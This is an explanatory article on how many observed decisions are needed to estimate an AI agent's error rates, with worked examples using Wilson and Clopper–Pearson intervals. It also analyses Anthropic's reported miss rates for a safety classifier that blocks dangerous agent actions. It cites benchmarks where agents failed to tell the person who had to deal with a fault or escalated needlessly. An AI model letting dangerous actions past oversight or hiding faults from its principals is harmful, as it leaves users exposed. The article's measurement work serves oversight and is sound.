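# How many observed decisions are needed to estimate the error rates of an automated agent

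## What is counted as an error, and what does a confidence interval say?

An automated agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running a command or issuing a refund, as well as answering questions. Many agents can also escalate a decision, which means handing it to a person instead of acting on it. An agent can err by acting on a case that a person should have seen, or by escalating a case it could have settled. Nobody can tell from the agent's design how often it makes each error, so someone has to check a sample of its decisions and count the errors. We can use sampling statistics to work out how many decisions to check.

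The question has become practical as companies hand approvals to software. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its paid plans now rely instead on a classifier, a second model that judges the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Whether the classifier is a good replacement for asking the user depends on error rates.

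### Asking and acting

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, split an agent's work on a case into two steps. The agent first predicts the right answer, then decides whether to implement it or escalate. They point out that the second step occurs even when nobody designed it, because an agent that makes a tool call or commits a change has chosen not to escalate. In their tests of eight language models, the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%. The top figure is a fitted value, and it means that the model still escalated most cases it was almost sure to get right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this accuracy, so a team that swaps one model for another has to measure it again.

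Failing to ask is a different error from choosing a poor action. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, lists the two separately. In one kind of failure, the agent noticed a fault or conflict but never told the person who had to deal with it. In another, it took a crude first option, such as cancelling, when a workable alternative existed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) likewise treats asking as a separate decision, whose best policy depends on how many searches for the missing fact have failed and when a person is free to answer.

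The difference hardly affects the arithmetic. In both cases a reviewer marks each decision right or wrong, and the error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number that could have been wrong. Twenty wrong refund amounts among 200 refunds give the same estimate, with the same uncertainty, as 20 missed escalations among 200 cases that needed escalation.

### One month of decisions

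For example, an agent might make 10,000 decisions a month, 200 of which should go to a person. Here, a decision should go to a person if the agent, acting alone, would take an action that is wrong in itself or that it has no authority to take. The agent escalates 480 decisions, 180 of them correctly.

| | Should go to a person | Agent could handle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 180 | 300 | 480 |
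| Agent acted alone | 20 | 9,500 | 9,520 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed escalation rate | Of the cases that should have gone to a person, the share on which the agent acted alone | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Needless escalation rate | Of the cases the agent could have handled, the share it handed over | 300 / 9,800 | 3.1% |
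| Unreviewed error rate | Of the actions taken without review, the share that were wrong | 20 / 9,520 | 0.21% |
| Base rate | Of all cases, the share that should go to a person | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |

The same 20 mistakes give an error rate of 10% when divided by the 200 cases the agent should have escalated, or 0.21% when divided by all the cases it settled alone. A manager who wants to know how well the agent recognises cases beyond its ability needs the first rate, while a customer whose case the agent has settled alone needs the second. The overall error rate, 320 mistakes in 10,000 decisions or 3.2%, is best avoided because an agent that never escalated anything would have a lower rate, with 200 mistakes or 2%.

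Medicine has used this table for decades under other names. The missed escalation rate is one minus a test's sensitivity, the needless escalation rate is one minus its specificity, and the unreviewed error rate is one minus its negative predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a screening test on 2,162 men, 499 of whom had significant prostate cancer. The test missed ten of those 499 men, or 2%, and those ten made up nearly 4% of the 273 men it cleared.

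The unreviewed error rate also moves when the agent does not. Write *m* for the missed escalation rate, *f* for the needless escalation rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

$$\text{unreviewed error rate} = \frac{m\,b}{m\,b + (1-f)(1-b)}$$

With the numbers above, this gives 0.21%. If the base rate rose from 2% to 10% while *m* and *f* stayed the same, it would give 1.1%, about five times as much. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, but grant that they can shift with the population. The assumption seems less reliable for an agent, because the hard cases in a month that has more of them may well be of different kinds.

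### Ten thousand decisions, two hundred observations

Claims about large samples tend to mislead because each error rate has its own denominator. If a team observes 10,000 decisions and the agent should have handed over 200 of those cases, only those 200 count toward the missed escalation rate. The other 9,800 show how the agent treats cases it could handle.

*An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* includes a table for medical tests that shows how the required sample grows as a disease becomes rarer. To estimate a sensitivity of about 50% with a 95% interval ten percentage points wide, a study needs 804 people if half of them have the disease and 8,040 if one in twenty does. In both cases, 402 of the people studied have the disease. At the agent's base rate of 2%, finding 402 relevant cases would take about 20,100 decisions.

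Published tests of agents show the same imbalance. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the classifier, the company reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. The first figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls. The second comes from 52 actions, so it rests on about nine misses, and one more or one fewer would move it by two percentage points. The set is small for a reason that no budget quickly removes: the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice and label it. (A block here is not quite an escalation. The agent first looks for a safer route, and a person comes in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.)

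The unit of counting must also be specified. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a study of software that filters false alarms from patients monitored at home, counts whole cases, each containing several stretches of data. A case counts as a false escalation if the software escalates any one stretch. If a case had ten independent stretches, a 1% chance of a false alarm per stretch would become nearly 10% per case. For an agent that runs commands, the unit could be a single command, a chain of commands or a finished task, and the error rate for one is a poor guide to the others. In the running example, the unit is one decision.

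### The true rate and the estimate

If reviewers checked all 10,000 decisions and made no mistakes, the missed escalation rate for that month is exactly 10%. But the team wants to know how the agent will treat future cases, and for that purpose the 200 cases are a sample. The true rate is the share the agent would miss over an endless supply of cases of the same kind. The 10% is an estimate of that rate, and another month with the same agent and the same kind of cases might have given 8% or 13%.

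The statistical literature on language models now views test results as samples from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", and *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, treats a score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to account for chance variation in which questions were included in the set.

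Inferring the true error rate from a sample requires two conditions. The sample should be random, so that every case of the relevant kind had the same chance of selection. Reviewing only cases that drew complaints violates this condition. The decisions should also be independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about another. If an agent misreads one instruction and issues fifteen identical wrong refunds, those errors are not independent, and together they provide little more information than one.

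Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those were also the hardest for a classifier to detect, the true miss rate is above 17%, but we can't tell from the data whether they were. The miss rate also depends on the kind of case. The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic says that a later figure, a 7% miss rate on attacks built by outside testers, is not the rate on real traffic.

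### What the 95% refers to

A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 20 misses in 200 cases, the 95% Wilson interval, one common choice, is 6.6% to 14.9%.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the method's coverage, the share of the intervals it produces that contain the true value. If 1,000 companies ran the same agent on the same kind of work, and each checked its own 200 cases and computed its own interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate and about 50 would not. No company could tell from its own data which group it was in. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95% holds only over valid applications of the method. If the sample was not random or the decisions were not independent,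 the intervals may contain the true rate far less than 95% of the time.

The 95% describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the true rate. It is commonly misread as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 6.6% and 14.9%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate the error with a deliberately silly method for estimating an average: take two measurements, then report the interval from minus infinity to infinity if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of the intervals produced this way contain the true average, so this is a proper 50% method. But the infinite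 interval certainly contains the average and the empty one certainly doesn't, so neither has a 50% chance of containing it.

Even for realistic intervals, the confidence level can differ from the probability that the true rate lies inside the interval. If the same agent had missed close to 3% of such cases in each of the past twelve months, a sensible manager would not be 95% sure that the true rate is now above 6.6%. Calculating a probability for the true rate from the data requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand, and the resulting range is a Bayesian credible interval. For a simple proportion with weak prior assumptions, the two intervals are often nearly the same, so reading the confidence level as a probability is misleading mainly when much is already known about the rate.

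A team that watches an agent month by month is more likely to make a second mistake, which is to expect a 95% interval to contain 95% of future estimates. Next month's estimate has its own sampling error, and Greenland and colleagues put the chance that it falls inside this month's interval at 83% for two equally large studies under ideal conditions. At that rate, about one month in six would seem to show a change even if the agent's error rate had stayed the same.

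Statisticians disagree about whether the width of an interval measures precision. Greenland and colleagues say it does if the model is correct, while Morey and colleagues say the two have no necessary connection. Morey's objection also applies to proportions. If the 200 cases are split randomly into two halves, one may show 7 misses and the other 13. The Wilson intervals are then about 10 and 13 points wide, although each half holds 100 cases and deserves equal weight in the average. The objection has less force before the data arrive, when the sample size is chosen. The precision that matters then is how far estimates from 200 cases typically fall from a true rate of 10%, which is a fixed property of the plan.

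### Two meanings of calibration

Many agents attach a confidence score to each decision and escalate when the score falls below a threshold. "Calibration" can then mean two things, and *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju) uses the word for both.

Calibration can mean adjusting the threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, which is to collect decisions with known answers, compute a score for each, sort the scores, and use the one at a chosen rank as the threshold. Calibration can also mean that the scores match how often decisions are right, so that about 90% of the decisions scored 90% are right.

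Good calibration and a good threshold don't guarantee each other. An agent whose scores all run ten points too high is badly calibrated, but raising the threshold by ten points restores the decisions that accurate scores would have produced. The agent in the running example could score every case at 98%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, since it could handle 98% of cases, but no threshold could pick out the 200 that belong with a person. Averages can also hide poor calibration. DiSorbo and Ju inferred from one model's behaviour that its estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but across individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Here, "calibrated" describes only scores, and choosing the cutoff is called "setting a threshold".

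### Rough and fine

How precisely a rate needs to be known depends on convention and budget. Here, rough precision means that the estimate is within about 30% of the true rate with 90% confidence, so for a true rate of 10% it would fall between 7% and 13%. Fine precision means within about 10% of the true rate with the same confidence, or between 9% and 11%. Rough precision takes about 30 observed errors and fine precision about 271, since a margin three times narrower needs nine times as many. One month of the running example yields 300 needless escalations, enough for a fine estimate of their rate, but only 20 missed escalations, too few for even a rough estimate.

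How precise the estimate needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. Anthropic says that whether its classifier's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. For users who would otherwise switch off every permission prompt, the classifier is a large improvement whether the true rate is 10% or 30%, so even a very rough estimate is enough. Users who read each command carefully before approving it need a more precise estimate, along with some estimate of their own miss rate, because they have to compare the two.

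## How uncertain is an error rate after 20, 100 or 1,000 decisions?

Suppose reviewers find that one in ten of the decisions they check is wrong. If they checked 20 decisions, the data are compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 30%. If they checked 1,000, the range is about 8% to 12%.

| Decisions checked | Errors found | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% |
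| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

The left-hand column counts only decisions on which the error in question was possible. The intervals come from Wilson's method, one of several for proportions. The method that most textbooks teach is simpler and gives a useful formula for planning sample size, but its intervals are unreliable when errors are few.

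### The margin of error

Score each checked decision 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, so that the average score is the observed error rate. If the true rate is *p*, a single score differs from it by 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and by −*p* with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of one score, meaning its average squared deviation, is then

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

When decisions are independent their variances add, so the number of errors in *n* decisions has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

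$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 200 cases and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. In large samples the observed rate approximately follows a bell curve centred on the true rate (this is the central limit theorem), and 95% of a bell curve lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin of error *e* is therefore *z* times the standard error, or 4.2 points in this case. Solving for *n* gives the planning formula:

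$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends this formula as a rough minimum for tests of software built on language models. In its example, a team that expects a score of 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points needs about 246 test cases. The next table gives the number of decisions needed for other margins of error at 95% confidence.

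| Margin of error | True rate 50% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

The formula requires the error rate that the team is trying to estimate. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, a team with no idea of the rate can safely use the 50% column, while a team that expects about 10% can plan for nearly two thirds fewer decisions. Thulin (2013) points out in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the planned sample will be too small if the true rate is closer to 50% than the guess was.

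Halving the margin of error takes four times as many decisions. In a sample four times as large, the number of errors typically strays from its expected value by only twice as much, because random deviations partly cancel, so the error rate strays by half as much. Early decisions therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than later ones. In the table of intervals above, going from 20 to 100 decisions lowers the upper end by 13 points, while the next 900 decisions lower it by only 5.

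The total number of decisions the agent makes doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that makes a million decisions a month doesn't need a larger sample than one that makes 10,000, if reviewers pick cases at random and the decisions are independent.

Percentage points are a sensible unit for common errors, but not for rare ones. A margin of one percentage point is tight for an error rate of 10% but useless for a rate of 0.4%. Rough and fine precision are therefore relative to the error rate.

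### Where the textbook interval fails

The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, puts the observed rate *p̂* in place of the unknown true rate:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 20 decisions contain no errors, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 correct decisions don't prove that the agent never makes errors. With 2 errors in 20, the interval runs from −3.1% to 23.1%. The lower end is negative for any sample of 14 or more decisions that contains one, two or three errors.

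Both faults occur in real tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed textbook intervals for models on a 20-question test in which agents spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the intervals had zero width, and others extended past 0% or 100%.

Cutting off the part of the textbook interval below zero doesn't fix it, because the rest is also too close to zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of the relevant cases and so misses 12%. With 300 relevant cases, the textbook and Wilson intervals for the miss rate nearly agree, at 8.3% to 15.7% and 8.8% to 16.2%. With 30, the textbook interval is 0.4% to 23.7% and the Wilson interval is 4.5% to 28.1%. A team that relied on the textbook interval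 for a safety check would dismiss a miss rate of 26%, which the data do not rule out, and so could underestimate the risk.

A larger sample can make the nominal 95% interval less likely to contain the true error rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval's coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 decisions, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because errors come in whole numbers. When a sample contains exactly one error, the upper end of the interval is about 2.96 divided by *n*, which is just above 0.5% at 591 decisions and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, and at 592 decisions all of their intervals miss the true rate.

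Textbooks usually add a rule for when the interval is safe to use, such as at least five expected errors and five expected correct decisions. Brown and colleagues examined the rules in 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. In large samples with five or more expected errors, the textbook interval's coverage can still fall to about 87%, while Wilson's stays above 93%.

### Three better intervals

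**Wilson.** The textbook method computes the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through the candidate true rates, computes the standard error at each, and keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observation. The limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation. For *x* errors in *n* decisions, with *p̂* = *x*/*n*, they are

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

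For 2 errors in 20, *z*² is 3.84, so the centre is (2 + 1.92) / (20 + 3.84), or 16.45%. The half-width is (1.96 / 23.84) × √(1.8 + 0.96), or 13.66 points, which gives the interval of 2.8% to 30.1% in the first table. The formula in effect adds about four decisions, half of them wrong, to the sample. This raises the centre above the observed 10% here but has little effect in a sample of 1,000.

A simpler variant, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds two errors and two correct decisions to the observed counts and then applies the textbook formula. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than 40 decisions, where it differs little from Wilson's interval.

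**Clopper–Pearson.** This method uses the exact binomial probabilities (the chances of each possible number of errors) instead of a bell curve. The upper limit is the true rate at which *x* or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\Pr(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025$$

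Here *X* is the number of errors in *n* decisions, and the chance of exactly *k* errors at a true rate *p* is

$$\Pr(X = k \mid p) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\;p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Software finds both limits as quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. If *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) curve lies, then

$$p_L = B(0.025;\; x,\; n-x+1), \qquad p_U = B(0.975;\; x+1,\; n-x)$$

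With no errors, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is simply 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or 16.8% for 20 decisions.

**Beta posterior.** This method produces a Bayesian credible interval. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the data arrived, then after *x* errors in *n* decisions the probabilities follow a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) curve, and the middle 95% of it is the interval:

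$$B(0.025;\; x+1,\; n-x+1) \quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\; x+1,\; n-x+1)$$

A popular variant, the Jeffreys interval, replaces each added 1 with ½. For 2 errors in 20, it runs from 2.1% to 28.4%.

| Method | 0 errors in 20 | 2 errors in 20 | 10 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 0% to 0% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
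| Beta posterior, all rates equally plausible | 0.1% to 16.1% | 3.0% to 30.4% | 5.6% to 17.5% |

Avoiding the first interval matters much more than choosing among the last three. Wilson's interval is a good default because anyone can compute it in a spreadsheet and its coverage is close to 95% for most true rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, recommends it for repeated attempts at a task, even as few as three.

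The Clopper–Pearson interval suits cases that require guaranteed coverage. If the decisions are independent and share one true error rate, its coverage never falls below 95%, and Thulin notes that some regulators insist on such a method. By Thulin's formulas, it needs roughly 1/*e* more decisions than the Jeffreys interval to reach a margin of *e*. That is 20 more for a margin of 5 percentage points and 100 more for a margin of 1 point, almost regardless of the error rate.

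Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteeing at least 95% coverage justifies the wider intervals of the Clopper–Pearson method. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" because its actual coverage is often well above 95%. Thulin replies that the binomial model, unlike most models in statistics, is often literally true, so the guarantee can hold in practice. That defence is weaker for agents than for, say, a random sample of machine parts, because an agent's decisions are often related, and then no method based on the binomial can guarantee its stated coverage.

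The Beta posterior suits a team that wants a probability for the true rate or has earlier evidence to include. After 10 errors in 100 decisions, it gives about a 91% chance that the true rate is below 15%, if all rates are treated as equally plausible at the start. That assumption has the same effect as adding one wrong and one right decision to the data, which can substantially raise the estimate for an agent that errs once in a thousand decisions. A team could start from last quarter's results instead, which would narrow the interval. But Bowyer and colleagues caution that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that an arbitrary prior can bias the result.

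Many software packages also offer a bootstrap interval. The software draws thousands of new samples from the observed decisions, with repeats allowed, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of their error rates. This method has the same flaw as the textbook interval, because if the original sample has no errors, the new samples have none either. Anglin found that the basic bootstrap and the textbook interval were the least accurate of the methods compared. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo's own software reports no statistics below 15 cases.

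### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested interval methods by simulating data from known success rates and checking whether each interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), or 80,000 in total. They computed five intervals for every dataset, using the textbook method, a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, the Beta posterior, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

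At 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and the Beta posterior came close to it even in the smallest samples, and Clopper–Pearson was too wide. The textbook interval does worse as samples shrink. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, for samples of 20, it contained the true rate 85.1% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for Wilson's.

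A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions may not sound alarming, but it is an average over all true rates. Only about one in twenty of the simulated rates would correspond to an error rate below 5%, which is where a usable agent ought to be. Bowyer and colleagues also ran checks at three fixed success rates, the highest of which was 95%, and saw much the same pattern. They did not fix a rate for rarer errors. The binomial probabilities give the exact coverage there, again for 100 decisions and a nominal 95%:

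| True error rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 98% |

At a true rate of 1%, 37% of samples of 100 contain no errors, and in each of them the textbook interval is 0% to 0%. (The Beta posterior has the same coverage as Wilson's interval at all three rates.)

Wilson's interval has its own weakness at still lower error rates. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage drops to about 84% when a sample would contain 0.18 errors on average. Most such samples have no errors, and the interval contains the true rate. But about one in six has an error, and Wilson's lower limit for a single error is just above the true rate. In those samples the interval overstates the agent's error rate, which for most purposes is less harmful than understating it. A team that expects to see no errors or one can avoid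 the problem by using Clopper–Pearson.

### Anthropic's test of its classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic reported its classifier's error rates as percentages, without counts or intervals. The counts below are inferred by multiplying each percentage by the size of its dataset, and the intervals are Wilson intervals.

| What the classifier did | Reported rate | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
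| Blocked harmless actions in real traffic | 0.4% | 40 of 10,000 | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Let through dangerous actions from real sessions | 17% | 9 of 52 | 9.4% to 29.7% |
| Let through synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 57 of 1,000 | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The first count is uncertain because anything from 35 to 44 wrongful blocks would round to 0.4%, and the intervals for those counts together span 0.25% to 0.59%. For the dangerous actions from real sessions, 9 is the only whole number out of 52 that rounds to 17%, but it may not be an actual count. Anthropic also reports that the classifier's fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the same 52 actions, and no whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%. The figures may be averages over several runs. If so, the interval for the 52 actions is probably a little too wide, because averaging removes some of the classifier's own randomness, though not the uncertainty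 that comes from having only 52 actions.

There is therefore much better evidence on unnecessary interruptions than on missed dangers. A user can be fairly sure that the classifier blocked about one harmless action in 250, but the share of dangerous actions it let through could have been one in ten or nearly one in three.

The intervals for the two miss rates don't overlap, since the synthetic one ends at 7.3% and the real one starts at 9.4%. If the classifier missed real dangerous actions at the synthetic rate of 5.7%, only about one in 400 samples of 52 would contain nine or more misses. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and it is more likely that the two datasets contain different kinds of cases.

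Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. For example, on the 52 real actions, the interval for the classifier's miss rate is about 2% to 17% with the first stage alone and 9% to 30% with both stages. But the second stage only reviews actions that the first has flagged, and it can only confirm the block or release the action, so adding it can never reduce the number of misses. When two rates come from the same cases, comparing the results case by case is more informative than comparing intervals.

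In August 2026, Anthropic published counts for a later experiment, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands and let through 116, or 11%. If those commands are independent, the interval is 9.3% to 13.1%. Anthropic had strengthened the classifier by then, but the March figure is too uncertain to show that this lowered the miss rate from 17% to 11%. The March interval includes 11%, so a sample of 52 could easily have shown 17% even if the miss rate had been 11% all along.

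## How many errors must be seen before the rate is known roughly, or well?

A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for rare errors, and the planning formula gives a misleadingly small sample size for it. At a true rate of 0.5%, the formula gives 192 decisions, but 38% of samples of that size contain no errors.

Rough and fine precision avoid this problem because their margins are a share of the error rate. The number of decisions needed to reach either level depends mainly on how many errors appear in those decisions.

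### Relative precision

Write *r* for the relative margin, so that *r* = 0.3 means within 30% of the true rate *p*. In percentage points the margin is then *rp*. Putting *rp* in place of *e* in the planning formula gives

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{(rp)^2} = \left(\frac{z}{r}\right)^2\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A sample of *n* decisions contains *k* = *np* errors on average, so

$$k = \left(\frac{z}{r}\right)^2(1-p) \approx \left(\frac{z}{r}\right)^2, \qquad n = \frac{k}{p}$$

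When errors are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and the true rate drops out of the first formula. This happens because the variance of a count of rare errors is about equal to its average. A count that averages 100 typically differs from that average by about √100 = 10, or 10%, whether the errors come from 10,000 decisions or a million.

In the running example, one month of decisions is enough to estimate the missed escalation rate (10%) to within 35% of its value and the unreviewed error rate (0.21%) to within 37%, both at 90% confidence. The precision is similar because both estimates are based on the same 20 mistakes.

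### The Rule of 30

To be 90% confident (*z* = 1.645) that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate, a tester needs to see at least (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30 errors. Testers of speech and fingerprint systems call this the Rule of 30. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, credit it to George Doddington, a speech researcher. In their example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials give 90% confidence that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%.

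In a 2015 talk at NIST, *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, Iyer traces the rule to *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, by Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues. Iyer also extends the rule to other margins and confidence levels. The table gives Iyer's error counts, with those from the simple formula (*z*/*r*)² in brackets.

| Confidence | Within 30% | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
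|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 (30) | 73 (68) | 276 (271) | 1,090 (1,082) |
| 95% | 50 (43) | 103 (96) | 386 (384) | 1,550 (1,537) |
| 99% | 92 (74) | 187 (166) | 680 (663) | 2,650 (2,654) |

The gap is largest for wide margins at high confidence. At 95% confidence and a 30% margin, for example, Iyer gives 50 errors and the formula gives 43. The formula's margin is a percentage of the true rate, while Iyer's is a percentage of the observed rate. Suppose a sample should contain 43 errors on average but happens to contain 32. The estimate is then 26% too low, which is within 30% of the true rate. But 30% above 32 is only 41.6, so a margin based on the observed rate does not reach 43.

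When the estimate is too low, the band is narrower, and it misses the true rate once the estimate is more than 23% too low. When the estimate is too high, the band is wider, which helps, but at 95% confidence this gain is smaller than the loss from low estimates. A calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, confirms that about 50 expected errors meet the stricter condition. At 90% confidence the gain and loss come closer to cancelling, and both methods give about 30. Iyer describes the entries as approximate solutions to a nonlinear equation, so small differences mean little. Mansfield and Wayman give 260 errors for 10% instead of 276.

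From here on, fine precision means Iyer's 276 errors instead of the 271 of the simple formula.

### From errors to decisions

Dividing the number of errors by the true rate gives the number of decisions.

| True error rate | Rough precision (30 errors) | Fine precision (276 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 2,760 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 27,600 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 276,000 |

The entries in the first row are about a tenth too high because they leave out the factor 1 − *p*. As before, only decisions where the error was possible are counted. The agent in the running example misses 20 escalations a month, so reviewers who checked every decision would reach rough precision after a month and a half and fine precision after nearly 14 months. If the team halved the agent's error rate, both times would double. Reviewers can shorten these times by choosing which cases to check.

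Anthropic's published tests of its classifier look different when the margins are expressed as a share of the error rate. These margins are calculated from the formula at 90% confidence, using the error counts inferred earlier for the first three rows.

| What the classifier did | Errors | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| Let through dangerous actions from real sessions | 9 of 52 | ±50% |
| Blocked harmless actions in real traffic | 40 of 10,000 | ±26% |
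| Let through synthetic attempts to leak data | 57 of 1,000 | ±21% |
| Let through clearly dangerous commands (August 2026) | 116 of 1,053 | ±14% |

The last three rates are known roughly, and none is known well. The August test used about a tenth as many cases as the test on harmless traffic, but it measured its rate more precisely because it produced nearly three times as many errors. A rough estimate for the real dangerous actions would take about 150 to 170 cases instead of 52.

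A rule from machine learning falls between rough and fine. *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998), a study of handwritten character recognition, recommends testing at least 10,000 statistically independent characters when the expected error rate *p* is about 1%. That is 100/*p* decisions, or about 100 errors. With a test of that size, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no worse than 1.25 times the observed rate of the best recogniser. A difference between two recognisers is also significant if it is at least 0.3 times that observed rate, such as 100 errors against 70.

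The first guarantee is one-sided. It limits how far the recogniser's true error rate can exceed the observed rate, but the true rate could be much lower. If the true rate is 1.25 times the observed rate, the estimate is 20% too low. By the simple formula, about 68 errors would be enough to rule out a larger underestimate, so the recommended 100 is more than this formula requires. With 100 errors, the two-sided margin is about 16% at 90% confidence or 20% at 95%.

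Guyon and colleagues suggest collecting the 10,000 characters as 100 from each of 100 writers. Mansfield and Wayman would object that repeated samples from one person are not equivalent to samples from different people, which is why they call the Rule of 30 over-optimistic. Every number in this section is based on the assumption that decisions are independent.

### Stopping at a fixed number of errors

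If an estimate takes 30 errors, Iyer's method uses a performance goal to fix the sample size before the test begins. For a goal of a 1% error rate, the tester solves *n* × 0.01 = 30 and gets a sample of 3,000. Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep checking until 30 errors have appeared, because the sample size is then random and not known in advance.

A team that samples until it has seen 30 errors cannot know in advance how many decisions it will need. At a true rate of 1%, the 30th error arrives after 3,000 decisions on average, but in one run out of ten the number falls outside a range of roughly 2,200 to 4,000. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average is 30,000. If the team instead fixes the sample at 3,000 decisions, it knows how many decisions it will review but not how precise the estimate will be. If the agent errs on 0.2% of decisions instead of 1%, the sample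 contains about six errors and the relative margin of error is nearly 70%.

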